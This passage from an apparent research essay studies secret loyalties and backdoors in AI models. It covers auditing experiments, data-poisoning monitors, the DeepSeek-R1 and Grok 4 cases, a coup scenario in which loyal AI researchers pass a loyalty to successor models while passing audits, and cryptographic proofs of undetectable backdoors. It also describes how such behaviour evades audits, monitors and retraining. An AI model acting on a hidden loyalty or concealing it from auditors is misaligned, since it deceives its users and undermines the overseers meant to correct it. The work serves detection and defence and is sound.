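Audits usually start with some suspicion, so Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew. At each of five levels of knowledge, they used five fixed black-box techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. They tried each technique 30 times per model. The table combines results from the three main models.

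| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result for any technique | All attempts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 17% | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | 33% | 52 of 450 |

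Knowing the principal helped, but knowing only the condition did not, possibly because most of these techniques try to get the model to describe its loyalty, and a name allows a more specific question. A model may have learned the behaviour without learning to describe it, so the zeros don't show that the models were deliberately keeping a secret.

Even a confession is hard to rely on, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden goals. Across the whole experiment, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but a human check confirmed only 71. Lamerton and Roger could tell the real confessions from the invented ones because they had planted the loyalty themselves. A real auditor would not know what loyalty, if any, had been planted.

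They also used Petri, an automated tool in which one model audits another through long conversations. At the first four levels, it scored the trained and untrained models similarly. At level 5, a human reader found the loyalty in 40% to 50% of the conversations with the three main models. But the smallest *untrained* Qwen gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A weak model can be talked into encouraging almost anything, so a positive result for a model of that size is not evidence of loyalty.

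A better test compares the suspected principal with similar people. When the auditors gave the 7-billion-parameter model full information but swapped in other politicians' names, the fixed techniques produced apparent evidence of loyalty in 4% to 8% of attempts, compared with 18% for the real principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that because a secret loyalty needs a specific principal, defenders have a starting point that they lack with accidental misalignment. A later section covers the cost of testing a long list of suspects.

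### Diluting the data, and searching it

About 65% of the main training data was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger then trained three more 7-billion-parameter models for which a much smaller share of the data was poisoned. They showed each model about 48,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and added more ordinary conversations, up to about 1.5 million for the most diluted set.

They also tested a simple defence in which Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated each from 1 to 5 by how concerning it was as training data. They gave Haiku no hint about politicians or loyalties.

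| Poisoned share | Acted when the condition held | Top-rated samples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Dilution had no clear effect on the loyalty, since the differences between the three activation rates are within sampling noise. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The fixed techniques did even worse on these models than on the main ones. With the principal's name, none succeeded more than once in 30 attempts.

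The monitor's percentages come from only 15 samples. One more or one fewer poisoned sample among the last three would change the 33% to 67% or 0%. The 33% is statistically consistent with a true figure anywhere from 6% to 79%.

There is still good reason to expect the percentage to fall as the poison becomes rarer, because correct alarms would decline while false alarms stayed about as common. In each dataset, the monitor gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations. Suppose a monitor flags 40% of poisoned conversations and 2% of ordinary ones, roughly what these runs suggest. In a dataset of a million conversations, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would flag 400 poisoned conversations and about 20,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer would have to read about 50 flagged conversations to find a poisoned one, compared with about 1,000 conversations sampled at random. Lamerton and Roger point out that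 a single find can be enough to start an investigation.

The poisoned data in this test was also easy to recognise, because it showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. The filtered answers in *Phantom Transfer* contained nothing so obvious. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler methods could evade the test's monitor entirely.

### How much harder a loyalty is than a backdoor

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model a fixed-trigger backdoor, training it to answer a set phrase with a set sentence praising the politician. The backdoor started to work after 640 to 832 training samples and worked every time by 896. The loyalty took about 60,000 samples and worked about 70% of the time. They attribute the difference to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour.

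Part of the gap comes from the extra data needed to teach a model when not to act. After about 1,000 samples, the backdoored model also produced the sentence in 21% of conversations that didn't contain the phrase, which would have exposed the backdoor at once. The rate didn't fall to 1% until 16,000 samples. A backdoor that worked reliably and rarely appeared without the phrase therefore took closer to a quarter of the loyalty's data than to a sixtieth.

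Either way, an outsider would find it hard to slip tens of thousands of conversations like these into a company's data. If this result holds for larger models, someone who controls the fine-tuning could more realistically plant a loyalty than someone who posts text on the web.

The most important limitation is that the loyalty often failed in unfamiliar conversations. The 70% figure comes from test conversations that broadly followed the pattern of the training data. When Petri was given full details of the loyalty and generated its own conversations, the diluted models acted on it in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 conversations. A loyalty this unreliable is of little use to an attacker. The unreliability also makes the audit results harder to interpret, because auditors are unlikely to observe behaviour that rarely occurs, and a loyalty reliable enough to be useful might be easier to catch. Lamerton and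 Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable, but they haven't shown that it would then stay hidden.

Lamerton and Roger also acknowledge that 20 or 30 attempts per test is few, and that their AI judge made mistakes. Its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases, and the other five were false positives for loyalty, so the real activation rates are probably a little lower than reported. All the audits were black-box, and they conclude that defenders will probably also need white-box audits and checks on the training data.

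### Three conditions for a catastrophe

A model that encourages a few extremists could get people killed, but it couldn't take over a government. Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold: an attacker can train the loyalty they want, the model can conceal it, and the model has both the ability and the position to advance the goals of whoever it serves.

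The first condition can fail if the model learns something other than what the attacker intended. Banerjee's example is an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un and instead gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general, which is much easier to notice. He doubts this will stop attackers, because the models in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment mostly behaved as intended.

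However, the model trained without negative examples did go wrong in this way. Lamerton and Roger could correct it because the loyalty was narrow enough for them to list the likely mistakes. Someone training a model to have a broad loyalty would have to anticipate mistakes in every subject it might discuss. The evidence so far supports the first condition for narrow loyalties but does not settle whether it holds for broad ones.

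Evidence is mixed on whether such training can be kept secret. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) says that hidden intentions in language models, including those a developer induces deliberately, "remain difficult to detect in practice". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal production models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. However, Davidson wrote in a January 2026 note for Forethought that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time.

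Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, count against Davidson's estimate for narrow loyalties, but he may still be right about broad ones. A narrow loyalty can stay hidden because the model almost never has reason to act on it, whereas a model with a broad loyalty would have to judge in each conversation whether it was safe to act. Banerjee considers concealment the least certain of his three conditions. Defenders can read a model's written reasoning and block its private communication, which nobody can do to a human spy. He expects this to get harder as models improve.

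Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities would meet the third condition: doing AI research without human help, persuading people with superhuman skill, or controlling robots and other physical systems. He expects the first to arrive soonest, and models are already taking over much of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding that its Claude Mythos Preview could work on a task for at least 16 hours.

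According to company disclosures compiled by Pistillo and colleagues, the share of AI research work at Anthropic that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured, and people still make the major decisions.

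Human supervision is limited, however. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is one in every one to two million records the agents produce. In a trial they also describe, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. The researchers report no comparison group, so the figure doesn't show how often people would have chosen that option anyway.

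AI models are getting into a position to do damage before they can run the research alone. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect models to be able to do so between 2027 and 2028.

### Passing a loyalty on to the next model

Automated research matters so much here because a loyal model could then help to train its own successors. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025):

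1. An AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that openly obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Few human employees are left to notice.
3. The new generation develops the one after it and builds in the same loyalty.
4. Governments and armed forces eventually buy systems that descend from these models. They test what they buy, but the loyal models inside the company have already worked hard to make sure that it passes.

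The same essay concedes that the second step would be very difficult with the AI of 2025, because planting a loyalty in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. Detection methods should also improve. But outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, and may not get to see the training data or the model's internal activity. In a later note, Davidson says the danger begins when AI matches human experts at AI research.

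Banerjee thinks a loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time and do nothing but pass its loyalty on to its successors, which would leave defenders with little to detect. But the loyalty could still be lost or caught at any generation. Suppose each new model has a 90% chance of inheriting the loyalty intact and a 90% chance of passing its audits. The loyalty then has a 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%, chance of surviving ten generations. If both figures are 99%, the chance is about 82%.

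The argument therefore depends on how well a model could preserve its loyalty, which no experiment has measured. Treating the audits as independent may also be too optimistic, because a method that misses the loyalty in one generation will probably miss it in the next.

### Could defenders break the chain?

Later training might erase a secret loyalty. Banerjee imagines an attacker who plants one in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The developer's ordinary training in the last three months could remove it, unless the attacker has also trained the model to resist changes to its goals, which is harder than planting the loyalty. Planting it at the very end only delays this problem, because companies keep updating models after release.

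Backdoors survived further training in *Sleeper Agents* but slowly weakened in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Lamerton and Roger did not test whether the loyalty they trained into their model would survive further training.

Defenders could also try to remove a loyalty without knowing what triggers it. Davidson suggests an experiment in which the developer plants ten passwords, trains them all out, and checks whether an unknown eleventh disappears with them. In a related study from November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran. Adjustments based on general questions worked no better than random ones. Those based on the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger.

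Banerjee also proposes monitoring the people instead of the models. An attacker who uses AI researchers to plant a loyalty must tell them what to do in language that a monitor can read. Monitoring these instructions seems most useful against ordinary employees, since a chief executive might be able to switch off the logging. It also works only when the loyalty is first planted, because a loyal model can pass the loyalty on without new instructions.

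Another reply is that defenders with skill and computing power similar to the attacker's can plant loyalties in their own test models, learn what traces the method leaves, and search for those traces in the real model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise of this kind, in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams investigated it without knowing what the objective was. Banerjee adds that attackers need some way to check that the loyalty they planted works, and defenders might find the same test. He calls this a weak claim because he says only that such a test may exist, not that it is likely.

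Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that audits might not help much when auditors don't know what to look for. Because Lamerton and Roger knew the politician and the condition, they could write conversations that showed the models' loyalty about 70% of the time. Auditors who had the same models but not the politician's name found nothing. Attackers can also tune a model to pass a company's audits, so Davidson suggests that companies may need to restrict who knows the details of those audits.

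## How can a planted directive be told apart from an accident of training?

Lamerton and Roger trained their models to favour a politician, so they knew the behaviour was deliberate. With a commercial model, outsiders usually see only the behaviour and have to work out whether anybody intended it. Two cases from 2025 show how hard this is. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain groups and places that are politically sensitive in China, and xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions.

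### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of R1 on 50 coding tasks. The researchers added a short, irrelevant description of the client to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model rated how secure the code was. Checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers, this AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

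R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the increase is about 20 more vulnerable answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance would produce an increase that large in about two of the other 120 versions. The overall pattern is better evidence than this single result, because the researchers found significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

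In a follow-up, they repeatedly asked R1 for a complete website, using a prompt about Uyghurs that contained several triggers. Every version had severe security flaws. In one, anybody could open the page for managing user accounts. When they asked for a football fan club website instead, the flaws were much milder.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. The researchers ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

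CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from publicity about new risks, so it had little commercial reason to play down sabotage.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike favours emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant supplying insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

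The educational examples suggest that the code alone doesn't cause the change. A model can fit the insecure examples by learning to write flawed code or by learning to act like an assistant that harms its users. The second would affect its answers on every subject. Supplying flawed code is helpful when a user has asked for it to teach with, so the educational examples don't train the model to act like a harmful assistant.

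CrowdStrike suggests that something similar happened to R1 in reverse. DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. When those words appeared in a coding prompt, the model behaved worse in general and wrote less secure code.

This is plausible, but it differs from the original experiment in two ways. Political training would have to damage coding, whereas Betley and colleagues showed that training on bad code damages other behaviour. The damage would also have to appear only when the prompt contains certain words. A researcher could test the idea by taking a model without political training, fine-tuning it on censored political answers that contain no code, and giving it CrowdStrike's prompts. If its code for Tibetan clients became less secure, political training could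 explain R1's behaviour without sabotage.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

The explanation assumes that DeepSeek gave R1 political training, and there is good evidence that Chinese models censor political subjects. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Companies must register a service before launching it to the public, and CEIAS counts 611 registered services by November 2025.

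In 2026, Pan and Xu reported in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that they had asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality can't explain it. Switching to English made less difference than switching to a model from another country, so the language of the question can't fully explain it either. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one of the four released before the rules took effect. But its academic origins might explain its openness, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the law caused the censorship.

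In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the government named in each request.

| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
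| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in *support* of the government, but only 23.6% of requests that merely expressed support. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which targets collective action more than criticism. General caution about politics would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but Liu and colleagues can't tell whether it came from regulation, from safety training whose effects spread to related subjects, or from the training data.

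US government tests support the same conclusion. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as US models. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI later used a larger set of questions and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

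These evaluations had a political purpose. CAISI was carrying out President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI's 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contain no censorship results. Academic studies independently reached similar conclusions, which makes the main finding more credible.

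Some of the slant could still be accidental. Fortune (2026) reports on research into Chinese state media in an open training dataset, and notes no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A model developed anywhere could pick up a government's views just because its training data includes text from a country where the government controls the press.

### When the law requires the slant

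Censorship required by a published law is partly disclosed. Someone who asks DeepSeek's own app about Tiananmen Square can easily find out that Chinese services have to restrict such subjects. But some of the people affected may not know about the slant even though the law is public, so the directive can still be undisclosed.

The law sets out broad principles and doesn't describe how any particular model will behave. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored but that three non-Chinese models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Such an answer can mislead more than a refusal, because a user may take it as a neutral summary and not realise that something is missing. Pan and Xu found an even more misleading answer,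 in which a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese weapons scientist.

Censorship can also appear in unexpected places. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice for one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 purely financial questions. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a drinks company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. An analyst using a product like Composer 2, which launched without any mention of its Chinese base model, would have no reason to look up Chinese law.

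So the same censorship can be an open directive for one user and an undisclosed one for another. A short notice in the product would disclose the censorship to both. No published rule requires insecure code for Tibetan clients, so that behaviour would be an undisclosed directive for everyone if DeepSeek had intended it.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard documented an answer about Israel and Palestine in which 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported and told it to answer in one word. The displayed reasoning showed a search of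 Musk's posts on X, and Grok then answered "Israel".

Earlier in 2025, xAI employees had steered Grok by editing its system prompt, so the prompt was an obvious place to look. But the copy that Grok gave Willison did not mention Musk, and neither did the instructions for its search tool. The copy contained an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question.

Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. In support of this, when Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran several searches without singling out Musk and wrote a long comparison of both sides. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine".

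On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when asked for its opinion, Grok looked up what xAI or Musk had said to "align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to the prompt that Grok should base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

This explains what Grok did, but not why training produced a model that tended to agree with its owner. The tendency could have developed without anyone intending it, or xAI could have rewarded answers that Musk would like. The Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions* mentions his deliberate efforts to shape Grok, which makes the second possibility harder to dismiss.

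### Evidence of intent

A piece of evidence helps to separate design from accident only if it is more likely under one than the other. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence $E$ on the odds:

$$
\frac{P(\text{design} \mid E)}{P(\text{accident} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{design})}{P(E \mid \text{accident})} \times \frac{P(\text{design})}{P(\text{accident})}
$$

One good training record can matter more than a strong motive in telling design from accident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that an accident is four times as likely as design. She then learns that the behaviour benefits the company's owner. If 90% of planted directives and 45% of accidents would benefit the owner, the odds of design double from 1:4 to 1:2. She next finds training examples that reward the behaviour directly. If she would find such examples in 60% of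 cases of design but only 1% of accidents, the odds rise sixtyfold, to 30:1.

The table applies six kinds of evidence to the two cases.

| Evidence | What would suggest design | DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | Grok 4's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched comparisons** | The behaviour favours or harms one party but not similar ones | Milder flaws for a football club; no separate figures for the Islamic State or US clients | No reported test with a different owner |
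| **Benefit to a specific actor** | Someone gains from the behaviour as it actually works | Chinese state hackers might gain, but so might any other hacker | Musk's views get more influence, though users could see the searches |
| **Selectivity** | The behaviour stops sharply at a useful boundary | A modest rise in flaws that were already common | Contested questions only, and dependent on wording |
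| **Presence in the base model** | The behaviour first appears in the developer's own post-training | No reported test | No reported test |
| **Training records** | Data or rewards that teach the behaviour | None cited | None cited |
| **Testimony** | A detailed insider account that others can check | None cited from DeepSeek | xAI's explanation, which serves its own interests |

CrowdStrike could fill one of these gaps fairly easily by publishing a separate result for clients "run by the Islamic State", which it tested but did not report on separately. If R1's code was also worse for the Islamic State, that would suggest a general reaction to groups with a bad reputation. If it was worse only for the Chinese government's opponents, sabotage would become more plausible, although political training could still have caused the pattern by accident.

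A similar test for Grok would replace the company and owner named in its prompt. If Grok has a general habit of deferring to its owner, it should start looking up the new owner, but if it was trained specifically to consult Musk, it would probably keep searching for him. The result would be less clear if Grok had also learned in training that xAI built it.

Selectivity doesn't reliably distinguish a planted directive from an accident. Lamerton and Roger's main models almost never acted for other politicians, but only because the training data included examples of when not to act. An accident can also be selective. According to The Decoder, Grok didn't consult Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, but a model has little reason to consider its owner's views on that question. The US models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused far more requests about China than about other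 places, even though Chinese law doesn't govern their developers.

Testing the base model would show whether a behaviour arose before or during post-training, but not who caused it. A behaviour already present in the base model could come from ordinary web text or from an outsider's poisoned data. One that appears in post-training could be a side effect of training for something else, as CrowdStrike suspects happened with R1.

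Derived models add a little evidence about R1. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often had even stronger biases than R1, so the biases probably passed through R1's outputs. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash did not inherit its censorship. CTGT, the company that ran that test, sells distilled models and tested only one pair.

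On the available evidence, R1's insecure code is unlikely to be deliberate sabotage, because the flaws appeared inconsistently and were sometimes obvious. In one example, code for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in, so it would have failed before a hacker could exploit it. R1's political training was probably deliberate and may have caused the flaws, but nobody has shown that it did.

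Grok's searches also look more like an accident than a secret instruction, because the model displayed them to users and a small change of wording could stop them. It is still unknown whether xAI rewarded agreement with Musk during training, and only the company's training records or a knowledgeable insider could settle that.

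## Does mathematics set a limit on finding a hidden directive?

Without the politician's name, the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment couldn't find the secret loyalty, though a better method might have. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could hide behaviour so well that no practical method would ever find it. They have proved that this is possible in some settings, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. The answer depends on whether the defender can see the weights, on how the attacker planted the behaviour, and on which of four tasks the defender attempts:

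- detecting that the model contains a backdoor
- finding a single trigger
- reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers
- removing the behaviour

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. A phone, for example, checks the signature on a software update before installing it. The manufacturer uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for each update, and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check that the signature fits the update, but not to sign anything. If somebody changes the update, the old signature no longer fits.

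With a good signature scheme, a forger who has the verification key and has seen genuine signatures on many messages they chose still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new message in any feasible amount of time. If only one 256-bit string is valid, a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right.

Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

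### A backdoor that testing can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used signatures to add a backdoor to any model that sorts inputs into classes. Their example is a bank that hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The company trains an honest model, $h$, and adds a signature check that runs beside it. The check treats each application as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a block of bits $\sigma$ that could contain a signature. With $vk$ as the verification key, the altered model is

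$$
\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) =
\begin{cases}
(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \text{ under } vk \\
h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

An output of 1 approves the loan and −1 refuses it. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so they get the honest model's decision. The company can sell approvals by setting $y$ to 0, signing a customer's application and writing the signature into unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the application is 100,000 bits long and the signature 512, at most 513 bits change.

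Suppose the bank can submit as many applications as it likes but can't look inside the model. The proof that it won't find the backdoor has four steps:

1. The honest and altered models can give different answers only when an application contains a valid signature.
2. A tester who can tell the two models apart must therefore submit such an application at some point.
3. A forger could run the same tests on an honest model and use the public verification key to check every application the tester tries. Sooner or later, one would contain a valid signature that the company never made.
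4. That would be a forgery, which a secure scheme makes infeasible.

In symbols, let $A$ be any efficient testing procedure that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Then

$$
\bigl|\Pr[A^{\tilde h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{h} = 1]\bigr| \;\le\; \Pr[A \text{ submits a valid signature}] \;\le\; \text{a negligible amount}
$$

The proof holds however the tester chooses the applications, so a cleverer auditor or an AI system that writes millions of test cases would do no better.

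Access to the weights makes detection much easier. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the signature check. Inspection still wouldn't reveal a trigger, because the weights contain only the key for verifying signatures. Recording a signed application wouldn't let someone sign a different one either, whereas a leaked trigger for an ordinary backdoor works for anyone who learns it.

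Further training wouldn't normally remove the check either, because the training data contains no valid signatures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make a whole network immune to ordinary training by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one of the three votes, which isn't enough to change the result, so training leaves the weights as they are. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably become suspicious, because the network couldn't learn anything new.

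This proof applies only to behaviour with a secret trigger. If a travel assistant favours a sponsor's hotels for business travellers, a tester can expose it by posing as one. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied also responded to conversations that anyone could have written. A signature backdoor needs somebody to deliver the signed text to the model, although an email or web page might be enough if the model is an agent. An always-active loyalty can't be hidden this way, because it has to act in conversations that the principal has no part in.

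### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish the altered model from one without a backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this as strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, since someone with the weights can also run any black-box test.

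Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights $w_i$ of the final layer, and the model's answer is the sign of

$$
\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)
$$

Here $x$ is the input, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the random numbers. The attacker chooses a secret vector $s$ and draws the numbers so that every $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

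$$
\cos(\theta + \pi(2k+1)) = -\cos\theta
$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too. To anyone without $s$, the doctored numbers look like ordinary random ones.

Detecting the difference would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers also use those grid problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common, simple type of calculating unit. It relies on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data.

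The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could verify that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client could supply the random numbers or have several parties generate them together. Each use of the backdoor also risks revealing $s$, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find it by subtraction.

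These networks are very different from a language model, in which training adjusts all the layers. The backdoor may also be less powerful than it sounds. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker can with it. Models of this kind already have inputs that fool them, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

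Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks. Their backdoor lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. Without the key, finding any such pair is infeasible under standard assumptions. The proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random table that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ numbers, that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range, and that the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. The statistical difference between clean and backdoored models is then roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million values into 100, this is 0.01, so even a test with unlimited computing power would flag backdoored models at most about one percentage point more often than clean ones.

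The evidence is weaker for networks trained in the usual way. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two common types of image classifier, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoors without making the model unusable. They conjecture that nobody can detect these backdoors in practice but haven't proved it.

### The extension to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models by adding obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but people can't understand how. The paper uses a particularly strong kind, indistinguishability obfuscation. With this kind, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

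Their backdoored model contains a string made by a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short secret seed into a longer string that looks random. The backdoor activates when an input contains the seed. To see why nobody can detect it, imagine replacing the string with a truly random one. No efficient method would notice the replacement. But if the seed has $\lambda$ bits and the string $2\lambda$, the chance that any seed produces a random string is at most

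$$
\frac{2^{\lambda}}{2^{2\lambda}} = 2^{-\lambda}
$$

For a 128-bit seed, this probability is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. If no seed produces the string, the backdoor can never activate, so the model behaves exactly like one without a backdoor. Obfuscation then makes the two models indistinguishable.

For a language model, the attacker also has to hide the seed in a normal-looking prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a method for this exists and suggest, for example, a pattern of deliberate typos. They acknowledge that another model could correct the typos before the prompt reached the backdoored model, but they expect attackers could adapt.

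The theorem's biggest assumption is that honest developers obfuscate their models too. It shows only that a backdoored model is indistinguishable from an honest *obfuscated* one, so a buyer could avoid the problem by insisting on a model without obfuscation. Developers might legitimately refuse, since obfuscation would protect their trade secrets. For now this is hypothetical, because Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

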